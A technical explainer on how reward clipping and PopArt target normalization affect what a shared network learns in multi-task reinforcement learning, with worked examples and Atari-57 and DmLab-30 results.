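# Reward clipping and normalization when one learner trains on many tasks

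## How the size of a reward decides what a shared network learns

Reward clipping and reward normalization are reinforcement learning techniques that change the size of a reward, or of a quantity computed from it, before a program learns from it. They matter most when one neural network learns many tasks at once, such as dozens of video games, or mathematics and programming. Training on each task adjusts the same weights (the network's numerical parameters), and tasks with larger rewards usually change them more, regardless of their importance.

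Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program called the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number called the reward, which in a video game is typically the change in score. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually discounted so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later adds only about 0.37 to the present return.

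The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to each one. A value function is a learned prediction of the return from a state, or from a state and an action together. The advantage of an action is how much better it did than expected. In the simplest case, this is the return that followed minus the predicted value. If the value function predicted 500 points and the agent got 1,000, the advantage is +500.

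### From return to update

Training moves the weights along a gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast some quantity changes when that weight changes. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far they move. Many agents train a policy π and a value function v side by side, and Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, give the two updates in this form:

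policy update ∝ (G − v(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

value update ∝ (G − v(s)) · ∇ v(s)

G is the return that followed action a in state s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and ∝ ("proportional to") leaves out the step size and other constants. The policy update makes an action more probable after a positive advantage and less probable after a negative one. The value update comes from minimizing the squared error (G − v(s))², whose derivative contains the error as a factor.

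Both updates therefore contain the factor G − v(s), which grows in proportion to the return. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward in a task by 1,000. Early in training, when v is still close to zero, the factor is roughly G, which is 1,000 times larger. Later, when v has learned the new scale, both G and v(s) are 1,000 times larger, and so is their difference. The term ∇ log π depends only on the policy's probabilities, so nothing in the policy update offsets the change.

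When a value function's targets grow, the updates to the network's lower layers grow faster than the updates to its last layer. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) analyzed the two separately. The last layer's update grows linearly with the size of the targets. The update to the lower layers also passes through the last layer's weights, which have themselves grown to fit the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the lower layers' updates. In a multi-task network, all tasks usually share these lower layers.

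### Two tasks in one network

Suppose one network learns both a game that pays up to 1,000 points and a puzzle that pays up to 1, and a batch contains one attempt at each. The value function predicts half the maximum reward for each, and both attempts earn the maximum. To isolate the effect of reward size, assume ∇ log π has length 1 for both.

| | Game | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1,000 | 1 |
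| Predicted value | 500 | 0.5 |
| Advantage | 500 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the averaged policy update | 250 | 0.25 |
| Share of the two contributions | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The puzzle makes up half the data but contributes only a thousandth of the update. To contribute as much as the game, it would need 1,000 attempts in the batch for each attempt at the game. Where the two tasks would push a weight in opposite directions, the net push is 250 − 0.25 = 249.75 in the game's direction. The imbalance can be larger for the value function. If each task has its own output layer and the weights in those layers have already grown to fit their targets, the squared relation makes the ratio in the shared layers about a million to one.

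No single step size suits both tasks. With a step size of 0.001, the game moves the weights by 0.25 and the puzzle moves them by 0.00025. A step size 1,000 times larger would suit the puzzle, but the game would then move the weights by 250, which can push a deep network into a region where its errors are large.

The assumption of equal gradient lengths is a simplification. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that squared gradients were up to 33 times larger on simple arithmetic than on other mathematics tasks, and that differences in advantage did not explain the gap. Equal advantages therefore do not guarantee equal updates, though very unequal advantages make a large imbalance likely.

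Hessel and colleagues showed how bad the imbalance can get when they trained a single network on 57 Atari 2600 games, a standard test set. They used IMPALA, an agent that learns from many copies of the games running in parallel, and scored each game so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. With every reward clipped to the range from −1 to 1, the median score was 59.7%. With the original rewards it was 0.3%, so on at least half of the games the network did little or no better than random play. Adding PopArt, which rescales each game's value targets, raised the median on the original rewards to 107.0%.

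### Three causes of unequal updates

According to Hessel and colleagues, the size of a task's updates depends on how large its rewards are, how sparse they are, and how well the agent currently performs the task.

Differences in reward scale are the easiest to notice because they are often written into the rules. Rewards in Pong range from −1 to 1, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points.

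Capping individual rewards leaves much of the imbalance between games in place, because returns also depend on sparsity, or how rarely rewards arrive. Suppose every reward in two games is exactly 1, but one game gives a reward at every step and the other gives one every 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the return is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in the dense game and averages 1 in the sparse game. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate value network on each of the 57 games and recorded the length of its gradients. With the original rewards, the typical lengths for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping both the rewards and the prediction errors still left a spread of almost four orders of magnitude. Some of the remaining spread may come from differences between the games other than their returns, but whatever the cause, a fixed step size has to work across all of it.

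The size of an agent's returns depends partly on its skill, because it only receives the rewards it reaches. A beginner that keeps losing collects small returns even in a game with very large rewards. Hessel and colleagues tracked a running mean of the returns during training on the original rewards. It rose past 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude within one run, and in Q*bert they also varied with the agent's performance when it became unstable.

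Once the value function predicts well, the size of the updates depends on how far outcomes still vary around the prediction, so updates can shrink as the agent improves. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the value function has learned the agent's success rate, p. A success then has advantage 1 − p and a failure −p, so the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.18 at 90% and about 0.02 at 99%. Such a task affects the policy most when the agent succeeds about half the time, and very little when it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. In a game with an open-ended score, by contrast, returns can keep growing as the agent improves.

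Of the three causes, only the reward scale can be known before training. The frequency of rewards and the agent's skill both change as the policy changes, so no constant chosen in advance stays right. Suppose an engineer divides all of Crazy Climber's rewards by 2,500, the mean return at the end of training. Early on, when a return might be 25, the scaled return is 0.01 and the game has little effect on what the network learns. Dividing by 25 instead works at first but produces scaled returns of 100 later. In supervised learning, the engineer can usually measure the targets in a fixed dataset before choosing the constant. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the final range of returns is unknown until the agent has learned to achieve them.

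Imbalance between tasks can also grow during training. A task that dominates the early updates improves first, so its returns rise. If its score has no upper limit, these larger returns give it an even larger share of the next update.

### Why Adam does not solve the problem

Few engineers apply a raw gradient. They pass it through an optimizer, a rule that converts gradients into weight changes, and one of the best known adjusts for scale automatically. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight: m, of the gradient, and u, of its square (they write v, which here already means the value function). The weight then moves by

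step size · m / √u

apart from a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes c times larger, m grows by c and u by c², so √u also grows by c and the factor cancels. A single-task agent with all its rewards multiplied by 1,000 would take practically the same steps as before, at least where the gradient grows by one common factor.

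In a shared weight, the tasks' gradients are added together before they reach Adam. If the game contributes +250 and the puzzle −0.25, Adam receives 249.75 and divides it by a number of about that size, which gives a step of normal length. As fractions of that step, the game contributes about +1.001 and the puzzle about −0.001. Because Adam divides the whole sum by one number, the game's contribution is still 1,000 times as large as the puzzle's. Putting the tasks in alternate batches changes little, because u, the running average of squared gradients, covers many batches (about the last thousand at the usual setting) and comes mostly from the game's large gradients.

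The result is different for weights that only one task uses. Adam divides the puzzle's gradient of 0.25 by about 0.25, so the weight takes a full-sized step. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, derived this difference for vision networks with a shared body and a separate output "head" for each task. A constant factor on one task's loss (the error that training minimizes) cancels in that task's head but not in the shared body. Giving every task its own Adam optimizer restores the cancellation everywhere, but requires storing separate averages for each task.

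In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained one forecasting network on three artificial sources of sine waves with scales in a ratio of roughly 1:3.2:10. With their squared-error loss, the gradients were in a ratio of 1:10:100. Under plain gradient descent, the network learned the largest source about 50 times faster than the smallest. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length did not change this gap, while Adam narrowed it to about 10 times. The gap disappeared when all three sources had the same scale, so the sources did not differ in difficulty. Adam plausibly helped in part because the large source's gradients shrink once the network has learned it, which lowers Adam's divisor and lengthens the steps for the smaller sources.

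This was supervised learning on toy data, and the exact figures will not carry over to games or language models. But the IMPALA result is consistent with it. That agent used RMSProp, which, like Adam, divides by the root of a running average of squared gradients, and it still scored 0.3% on the original rewards.

### DQN and GRPO

The deep Q-network, or DQN, recurs throughout the literature on reward scaling. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learns from screen images to predict the return of each possible action and mostly picks the action with the highest prediction. Its training target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, so large rewards enter the squared error directly. Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training so that one step size could work for seven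 games. *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015, extended the method to 49 games. Each game still had its own network, and the games shared only the design and settings. Researchers later applied clipping to networks that share weights across games.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a method for training language models that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a learned value function, typically a second network about as large as the language model. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each with a reward r, and computes the advantage of answer i as

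Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation (std, a measure of spread) cover the answers in that group. The group's mean takes the place of the predicted value. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Developers soon applied the method beyond mathematics, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use in a large general-purpose model. The division by std(r) also cancels the units of the reward, which matters when prompts from many tasks share a batch: *GoLongRL* (2026) warns that removing it in multi-task training exposes the gradient to differences in scale between tasks.

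The choice among these schemes depends on which tasks each one lets dominate and whether it changes what counts as the best behaviour. Dividing all of a game's rewards by 1,000 changes the game's weight relative to the other tasks but not the ranking of policies within the game. Clipping can change that ranking. If it makes a reward of 1,000 equal to a reward of 1, a policy that collects two rewards of 1 outranks one that collects a single reward of 1,000. Division can still affect behaviour when the network is too small to master every task, because the relative weights then help decide which task it plays badly.

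## Clipping rewards and how it changes the best policy

The clipping rule in DQN is short. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. They did this only during training and tested the agents on the unmodified games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes the 2015 version of DQN as clipping all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. For a reward r, the two rules are:

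2013: r′ = sign(r)

2015: r′ = max(−1, min(1, r))

Replacing each reward with its sign and limiting it to the range from −1 to 1 give the same result in Atari games, where scores change by whole numbers. But a reward of 0.2 becomes 1 under the first rule and stays 0.2 under the second.

Clipping limits the size of the error derivatives, which makes it easier for several games to share one learning rate. Mnih and colleagues also warned that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can't distinguish rewards of different sizes.

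At first, clipping solved only a tuning problem, because each game had its own network. When researchers later trained one network on many games, clipping also had to balance the games against each other.

### Clipping rewards and clipping errors

DQN's temporal-difference error is the gap between its training target and Q(s, a), its current prediction for action a in state s:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

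Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers the actions a′ available there. Clipping the reward r has a different effect from clipping the error δ. The 2015 version of DQN did both, limiting each to the range from −1 to 1, as van Hasselt and colleagues note.

Suppose an action always pays 200 points and ends the game, and the network currently predicts 0. Reward clipping changes the target to 1, so the prediction settles at 1. With error clipping alone, the target is still 200, but the update treats the error of 200 as if it were 1, so the prediction climbs more slowly and eventually reaches 200.

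Error clipping can still distort predictions when outcomes are random. Suppose an action gives 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 10. With clipped errors, each win pushes the prediction up by at most 1 unit, while each loss pushes it down by the prediction's current value. The prediction settles at about 0.11, where the pushes balance (0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.9 × 0.11). The network would rank this action below one that reliably gives 1 point.

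Two other techniques called clipping leave the reward unchanged. PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and gradient-norm clipping shortens the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit.

### From total score to number of rewards

In a game where every non-zero reward is at least 1, the clipped rewards add up to the number of steps on which the agent scored. The original score is that number multiplied by the average size of a reward:

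score = number of rewards × average reward

Clipping removes the second factor. An agent trained this way learns to score often, and it gains nothing by scoring more each time.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, as *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, and clipping turns both into 1. To see how this can reverse a decision, suppose the agent has to choose between two routes, with a discount factor of 0.99. On one it eats a 10-point pellet at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. On the other it eats nothing until it catches a 200-point ghost at step 20. The pellet route is worth

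10 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + 0.99¹⁶ + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 44

and the ghost route is worth 200 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 164. After clipping, the factors of 10 and 200 both become 1, so the values are about 4.4 and 0.82. A single pellet at step 4, with a clipped value of 0.96, would already outrank the ghost.

Clipping can also reverse the ranking of routes that carry penalties. Suppose an agent loses 5 points at step 5 and another 5 at step 10 on one route, but loses 100 points at step 10 on a second route. If every penalty is clipped to -1, the best policy switches from the first route to the second, because the second has only one penalty.

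| Route | Value with original rewards | Value with clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Five pellets of 10 points | 44.4 | 4.44 |
| One ghost of 200 points | 163.6 | 0.82 |
| Two penalties of 5 points | −9.3 | −1.86 |
| One penalty of 100 points | −90.4 | −0.90 |

With clipped rewards, the agent chooses the 100-point penalty over the two small ones. It would even choose the 100-point penalty over a single 5-point penalty at step 5, which has a clipped value of −0.95, because the large penalty comes later. When an agent receives both positive and negative rewards, clipping can also turn a net loss into a net gain. For example, two gains of 10 points and one loss of 100 add up to −80, but to +1 after clipping.

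Clipping can also give good and bad policies the same return. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes a simplified version of Bowling in which a game consists of one throw and the reward is the number of pins hit. With clipped rewards, every policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal, so the agent has no incentive to learn to throw a strike.

In Asterix, clipping hides a large penalty. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, explain that the game's six-digit score counter returns to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. Under the original rewards, the best policy is to stop scoring just before that point. Clipping reduces the penalty to −1, which the next ordinary reward roughly cancels. This only affects agents strong enough to get that far, but so large a penalty can also disrupt training on the original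 rewards.

### When clipping does no harm

In Pong, every reward is already −1, 0 or 1, so clipping changes nothing. Clipping also preserves the ranking of policies when all non-zero rewards have the same size. For example, if every success earns 50 points and every failure loses 50, clipping divides all returns by 50. But if a success earns 50 and a failure loses 500, clipping shrinks the penalty for failure tenfold relative to the reward for success.

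Clipping can change the best policy when the agent can choose between many small rewards and a few large ones. If the average size of a reward stays about the same whatever the agent does, the policy that scores most often also has the highest total, even if individual rewards differ in size.

The effect of clipping also depends on the reward's units. Suppose a task pays either 0.20 or 0.90 dollars. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 leaves both rewards unchanged. In cents, the same rewards are 20 and 90, and clipping turns both into 1. Most Atari games have rewards outside this range, so clipping usually turns the score into a count of rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore describe clipping as built-in knowledge about Atari, which may not suit other tasks.

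### The comparison on 57 Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested what happens when an agent learns from the original rewards instead. They used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that picks the best next action with the current network and takes its value from an older copy. They ran it in three versions:

- the standard version, which clips both rewards and temporal-difference errors
- a version with neither kind of clipping
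- a version with PopArt in place of both kinds of clipping

A separate network was trained on each game for 200 million frames. The best agent for each game then played 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes, and its score was converted to a human-normalized score.

The published scores cover only the first and third versions, and the clipped agent's scores came from an earlier publication. These two versions differ in their rewards, treatment of errors and normalization, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reward clipping.

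The differences between games were large. The table gives the original game scores, with human-normalized scores in parentheses.

| Game | Clipped | Unclipped, with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 (36%) | 4,964 (70%) |
| Centipede | 5,409 (33%) | 49,066 (473%) |
| Gopher | 14,841 (677%) | 56,218 (2,597%) |
| Frostbite | 1,683 (38%) | 3,470 (80%) |
| Bowling | 68 (33%) | 102 (57%) |
| Pong | 20.9 (118%) | 20.6 (117%) |
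| Time Pilot | 8,339 (287%) | 4,870 (78%) |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 (620%) | 589 (−1%) |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 (20,814%) | 56,287 (2,837%) |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 83% more points. The gain in Bowling also fits the one-throw example. The two agents' scores in Pong were almost equal, as expected, because reward clipping has no effect in that game.

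The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where both scored zero. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median difference of 0.4% and a mean difference of 34% in human-normalized score, both in favour of PopArt.

The mean depends heavily on one game, Video Pinball. The human tester scored only 1,411 points more than random play in that game, so the PopArt agent's deficit of about 254,000 points becomes a drop of roughly 18,000 percentage points. Applying the published formula to the published scores reproduces the median of +0.4% but gives a mean of about −260%, or about +60% without Video Pinball. The reported mean of +34% presumably comes from treating that game differently. The median and the count of games are more reliable, and they suggest that the two agents were about equally good overall, with very different strengths.

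### Why the true reward sometimes gave lower scores

In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned a sensible strategy that scored badly. It shot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run.

Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to the agents' short horizon, since both agents used a discount factor of 0.99. The game runs at 60 frames per second and an agent chooses an action every four frames, so it makes 15 decisions per second. A reward 200 decisions away, or about 13 seconds, is discounted to 13% of its value. The test, however, adds up the points from as many as 27,000 decisions without discounting.

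Clipping and discounting can each make an agent's objective differ from the total score, but the two errors can happen to cancel, as in this made-up case. Suppose a risky move pays 1,500 points at once but ends the game, while safe play pays 10 points per decision for 2,000 decisions. Safe play earns 20,000 points, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its discounted value is only about 10 × 100 = 1,000. An agent that learns from the original rewards therefore takes the risky move and finishes with 1,500 points. With clipped rewards, the risky move is worth 1 and safe play has a discounted value of about 100, so the agent plays safely and earns the 20,000 points.

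A short horizon does not explain every loss. In Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command, the PopArt agent scored slightly less than random play. An agent that had learned to collect large rewards should have beaten random play, even with a short horizon. Training probably failed in these games, and the researchers had tuned the step sizes only roughly.

Rewards that grow during a game may be another cause. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Video Pinball, where the player can build up a multiplier that raises the points for each bumper hit. With unclipped rewards, the late, high-paying stages produce the largest errors and can dominate training. The agent may get worse at the early stages, even though it has to get through them to reach the later ones. Clipping limits this effect because every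 bumper hit counts as 1. This fits the PopArt agent's large deficit in Video Pinball, although nobody has shown that it caused the deficit.

### Later tests of clipping

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) ran a better controlled test in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used A2C, an agent that trains a policy and a value function together, and again trained a separate network on each of the 57 games. Their basic agent combined PopArt with three other adaptive parts, including a learned discount factor. They replaced only PopArt, using either reward clipping or the original rewards instead, and averaged eight runs per game.

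The agent trained on unscaled original rewards did very poorly, even with RMSProp and a limit on the norm of its gradients. Reward clipping did better than PopArt overall, by a margin that Hessel and colleagues call significant. PopArt did better on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in poor strategies. Clipping was the only hand-designed Atari technique in the study that kept a clear lead over its adaptive replacement.

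Clipping still performed better when agents adjusted their own discount factors to improve the undiscounted return, even though the fully adaptive agent's effective horizon reached almost 1,000 decisions or more in some games. A fixed short horizon is therefore a less complete explanation of clipping's advantage. Hessel and colleagues suggest that collecting rewards often is a good strategy in many Atari games and may make learning easier. They add that changing the rewards can affect how an agent explores and how much risk it takes, but they did not test these effects separately.

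They also tested two complete agents, without further tuning, on 28 simulated control tasks with continuous movements. The fully adaptive agent did much better than the one with the usual Atari techniques. This is little evidence about the effects of clipping itself, because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing. It does show that clipping doesn't help when rewards are too small, whereas adaptive scaling can enlarge them.

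Schaul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a stronger agent based on R2D2, which has a memory and learns from stored experience. They trained it on a billion frames per game with a discount factor of 0.997. Among the scaling methods they tried on an agent with a single value function, clipping gave the highest mean score. They ran each game only once, so results for individual games are uncertain. They also attribute clipping's success to the design of Atari games, and say that clipping can make Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. In Skiing, every step brings a large negative reward, which clipping turns into −1. But the clipped agent had the better Skiing score in the Double DQN comparison (−9,022 against −13,585), so removing clipping does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy.

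The outcome in Ms. Pac-Man also depends heavily on the agent. In the Double DQN comparison, the PopArt agent scored far higher than the agent trained on clipped rewards, but Schaul and colleagues found that a policy trained on clipped rewards could earn the higher total score in both Ms. Pac-Man and Alien. The reversal example proves that clipping can change the best policy, but we can't use it to predict which agent will score more after limited training.

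### When clipping is still a reasonable choice

Clipping is reasonable when non-zero rewards have similar sizes, or when scoring frequently is a good way to reach a high total. It needs no running statistics, and it prevents a single unusual reward from producing a huge training target. In Atari, it has repeatedly matched or beaten more principled methods on average.

Reward clipping is a poor choice when the goal of a task is to earn a rare large reward, or when a large penalty marks an outcome the agent must avoid. In those cases, clipping removes the information that matters most, and further training on the clipped rewards cannot restore it.

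Schaul and colleagues also tried a compromise in which one network had ten value functions, five trained on clipped rewards and five on the original ones, each with a different discount factor. Before each episode, the agent used a selection rule to pick the value function most likely to produce a high original score. This let it play for frequent rewards in games where doing so raised the original score, and Schaul and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over a single value function to this option. The improvement appeared only when they also balanced the scales of the ten training errors.

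Standard Atari agents still clip rewards. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Atari test environment, clips them to −1, 0 or 1 to match a widely used PPO implementation. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its policy and value function on clipped rewards but reports the original game scores. It also adds a bonus to the reward, whose size tracks the average clipped reward in the batch. Such additions are worth checking for when removing clipping from an existing agent, because a bonus tuned for rewards of 1 can become negligible beside rewards of 1,000.

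According to Dann and Thangarajah, R2D2 and Agent57, two of the largest Atari agents, learn from the original rewards and compress the value targets instead of clipping rewards. Their results are hard to compare with those of agents that clip, because the agents learn from different rewards even when they play the same game. Castro counts clipping among the design choices that define the learning problem and argues that researchers should state such choices explicitly.

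### How the distortion shows in a training run

The simplest check is to record both the original score and the sum of the clipped rewards for each episode. If the clipped sum keeps rising while the score stalls or falls, the agent is probably giving up large rewards for small ones.

Suppose an agent collects 120 rewards per episode with an average of 20 points, for a score of 2,400. Later it collects 180 rewards with an average of 12 points, for a score of 2,160. A training curve based on the clipped sum would show a 50% improvement, although the score has fallen by 10%. When all rewards are positive whole numbers, the score divided by the clipped sum is the average reward. If this ratio falls while the clipped sum rises, the agent is collecting more rewards of a smaller average size.

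Schaul and colleagues plotted each training episode as a point, with the number of non-zero rewards on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. In games where clipping distorts behaviour, training on clipped rewards tends to move the points right, while training on the original rewards tends to move them up.

These checks do not detect an agent that never discovers the large rewards, because its clipped sum and its score rise and level off together, as in ordinary convergence. Counting rewards by size can expose the problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, hundreds of pellets and almost no ghosts per episode would be a warning. A short run on the original rewards, with the targets normalized, or a record of human play can show whether larger rewards are within reach. When one network plays many games, each game needs separate figures, because a gain in one game's clipped sum can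 hide another game's falling score in the average.

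## Rescaling value targets with PopArt, for one task and for many

PopArt rescales the value function's training targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The rescaling part keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets and uses them to normalize each new target. The output-preserving part adjusts the network's last layer whenever those statistics change, so that its predictions in the original units stay the same.

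Van Hasselt and colleagues split the prediction into a normalized part n and two statistics:

n(s) = w · h(s) + b

v(s) = σ · n(s) + μ

Here h(s) is the output of the network's lower layers, and w and b are the weights and bias of its last layer. Gradient descent trains w, b and the lower layers, while the shift μ and the scale σ come from running averages.

### One update, step by step

For each new target Y, the algorithm takes four steps:

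1. Update the running mean μ and the running second moment ν (the average squared target) at a rate β between 0 and 1: μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY and ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY².
2. Compute the new scale, σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²).
3. Correct the last layer: w′ = (σ / σ′) · w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′.
4. Take a gradient step on the normalized error, (Y − μ′) / σ′ − n(s).

Suppose the running mean is 0, the second moment is 1, β is 0.0001, and the next target is 1,000. The mean becomes 0.1 and the second moment becomes 0.9999 + 100 = 100.9999. The scale is √(100.9999 − 0.01) ≈ 10.05, and the normalized target is (1,000 − 0.1) / 10.05 ≈ 99.5.

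For example, if h(s) is a single number, 0.4, with w = 2 and b = 0.5, the prediction before the update is 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. If only the statistics changed, the prediction would jump to 10.05 × 1.3 + 0.1 ≈ 13.2, although the agent has learned nothing new about this state. The correction sets w to 2 / 10.05 ≈ 0.199 and b to (0.5 − 0.1) / 10.05 ≈ 0.0398. The normalized prediction becomes about 0.119, and 10.05 × 0.119 + 0.1 is again 1.3. The same cancellation works for every state, because σ′(w′ · h + b′) + μ′ multiplies out to σ(w · h + b) + μ.

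In reinforcement learning, an accidental jump in the network's predictions would also introduce errors into the targets for other predictions, because targets usually contain the network's own prediction for a later state. PopArt computes these targets from v(s), in the original units, and then normalizes them.

### The limit on normalized targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that no target, however large, can exceed a fixed size after normalization:

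|Y − μ′| / σ′ ≤ √((1 − β) / β)

The proof is short. Write D for the distance between the new target and the old mean. The new mean moves a fraction β of the way towards the target, which leaves a distance of (1 − β)D. The new variance works out as (1 − β)σ² + β(1 − β)D². Dividing the squared distance by this variance gives

(1 − β)D² / (σ² + βD²)

and since σ² cannot be negative, the result is at most (1 − β) / β. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of the targets, but it does require the statistics to include the new target before the gradient step.

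With β = 0.0001, the limit on a normalized target is just under 100, and the target of 1,000 in the example is normalized to almost that value. An update of that size can still be harmful. If more targets of 1,000 follow, the scale grows, and the hundredth in a row is normalized to about 10. With β = 0.1, the limit is 3, and even the first target of 1,000 is normalized to 3.

A high rate, however, makes the statistics depend on only a few recent targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that it also distorts the distribution of the normalized targets and can push their variance far below 1. They suggest multiplying every normalized target by a desired standard deviation s, which scales the limit by s as well. With β = 0.1 and s = 1/3, the limit is 1 and normally distributed targets keep roughly their original shape.

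### Why the lower layers gain the most

The gradients show why the lower layers' updates grow with the square of the targets. An ordinary network without normalization predicts v = w · h + b. For the squared error ½(v − Y)², its gradients are

last layer: (v − Y) · h

lower layers: (v − Y) · w · ∇h

The gradients for the last layer and the lower layers both contain the error v − Y, but the lower layers' gradient also contains w, which also has to grow with the targets. The task doesn't require this extra growth in the gradient, because the last layer already supplies the larger scale.

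PopArt divides both the error and the last layer's weights by σ, which removes the factor of σ² from the lower layers' updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), PopArt makes the same predictions as an ordinary network whose lower-layer updates are divided by σ². The ordinary network's last layer keeps its full updates and can grow with the targets. Adam and RMSProp rescale the gradients in every layer, and engineers can combine either with PopArt.

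### Tests on rare large targets and on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested PopArt on a small supervised problem with rare, very large targets. A network with three hidden layers of ten units each received integers in binary and had to output their values. Most of the integers were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth was 65,535. The researchers compared three methods over 5,000 samples and 50 repetitions, using the best settings for each from a grid search.

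| Method | Best step size for the network | Best rate for the statistics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.0003 | none | Error hardly falls between the large targets |
| Rescaling without output preservation | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Faster learning, but high error after each large target |
| PopArt | 0.003 | 0.3 | Much lower error than the other two |

Plain SGD needed a small step size to stay stable on the large targets, so it learned slowly on all the others. Rescaling alone allowed a step size ten times larger, but each change in the normalization statistics shifted the predictions for the small integers. It therefore worked best with very slow updates to the statistics, and at that rate a normalized target can be as large as 100. PopArt could update the statistics at a rate of about 0.3, which limits normalized targets to about 1.5. RMSProp without target normalization did about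 as well as plain SGD.

Unlike the Atari experiments, this problem does not test PopArt under the feedback that occurs in reinforcement learning, because its targets never depend on the network's predictions. When each Atari game had its own network, the typical gradient lengths for 95% of the 57 games ranged from about 1 to 20 under PopArt. This range spans less than two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four under clipping and more than six with the original rewards.

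### One network for many tasks

A single mean and scale would not balance several tasks in one network, because the task with the largest returns would largely determine both. Hessel and colleagues therefore gave each task its own output layer, or head, for the value function, along with its own μ and σ. An attempt at task i updates only head i and the shared layers. The policy update becomes

((G − μᵢ) / σᵢ − nᵢ(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

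Since vᵢ = σᵢnᵢ + μᵢ, the factor in front equals (G − vᵢ(s)) / σᵢ, the ordinary advantage divided by the task's scale.

In the earlier example, a game pays up to 1,000 points and a puzzle pays up to 1. If each attempt earns either the maximum or nothing, with equal probability, the mean and standard deviation of the returns are both 500 for the game and both 0.5 for the puzzle. If each value head predicts the mean, a success has an advantage of 500 in the game and 0.5 in the puzzle. Dividing each advantage by its task's standard deviation makes both equal to 1.

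The policy has no task-specific heads and receives no task label, so the agent has to infer which game it is playing from the screen or from early rewards. The label is used only during training, to select the value head and statistics. Since the agent does not need the value function to choose actions, the finished policy runs without the label.

Hessel and colleagues added this scheme to IMPALA and trained it on Atari-57, a set of 57 Atari games, and DmLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, including navigation, memory and laser tag. The table gives the median human-normalized score for Atari-57 and the mean for DmLab-30, with each DmLab-30 task's score capped at 100%.

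| Test | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-57, clipped rewards, random starts | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari-57, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Atari-57, original rewards, random starts | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Atari-57, original rewards, human starts | 1.0% | 93.7% |
| DmLab-30, training tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| DmLab-30, test tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

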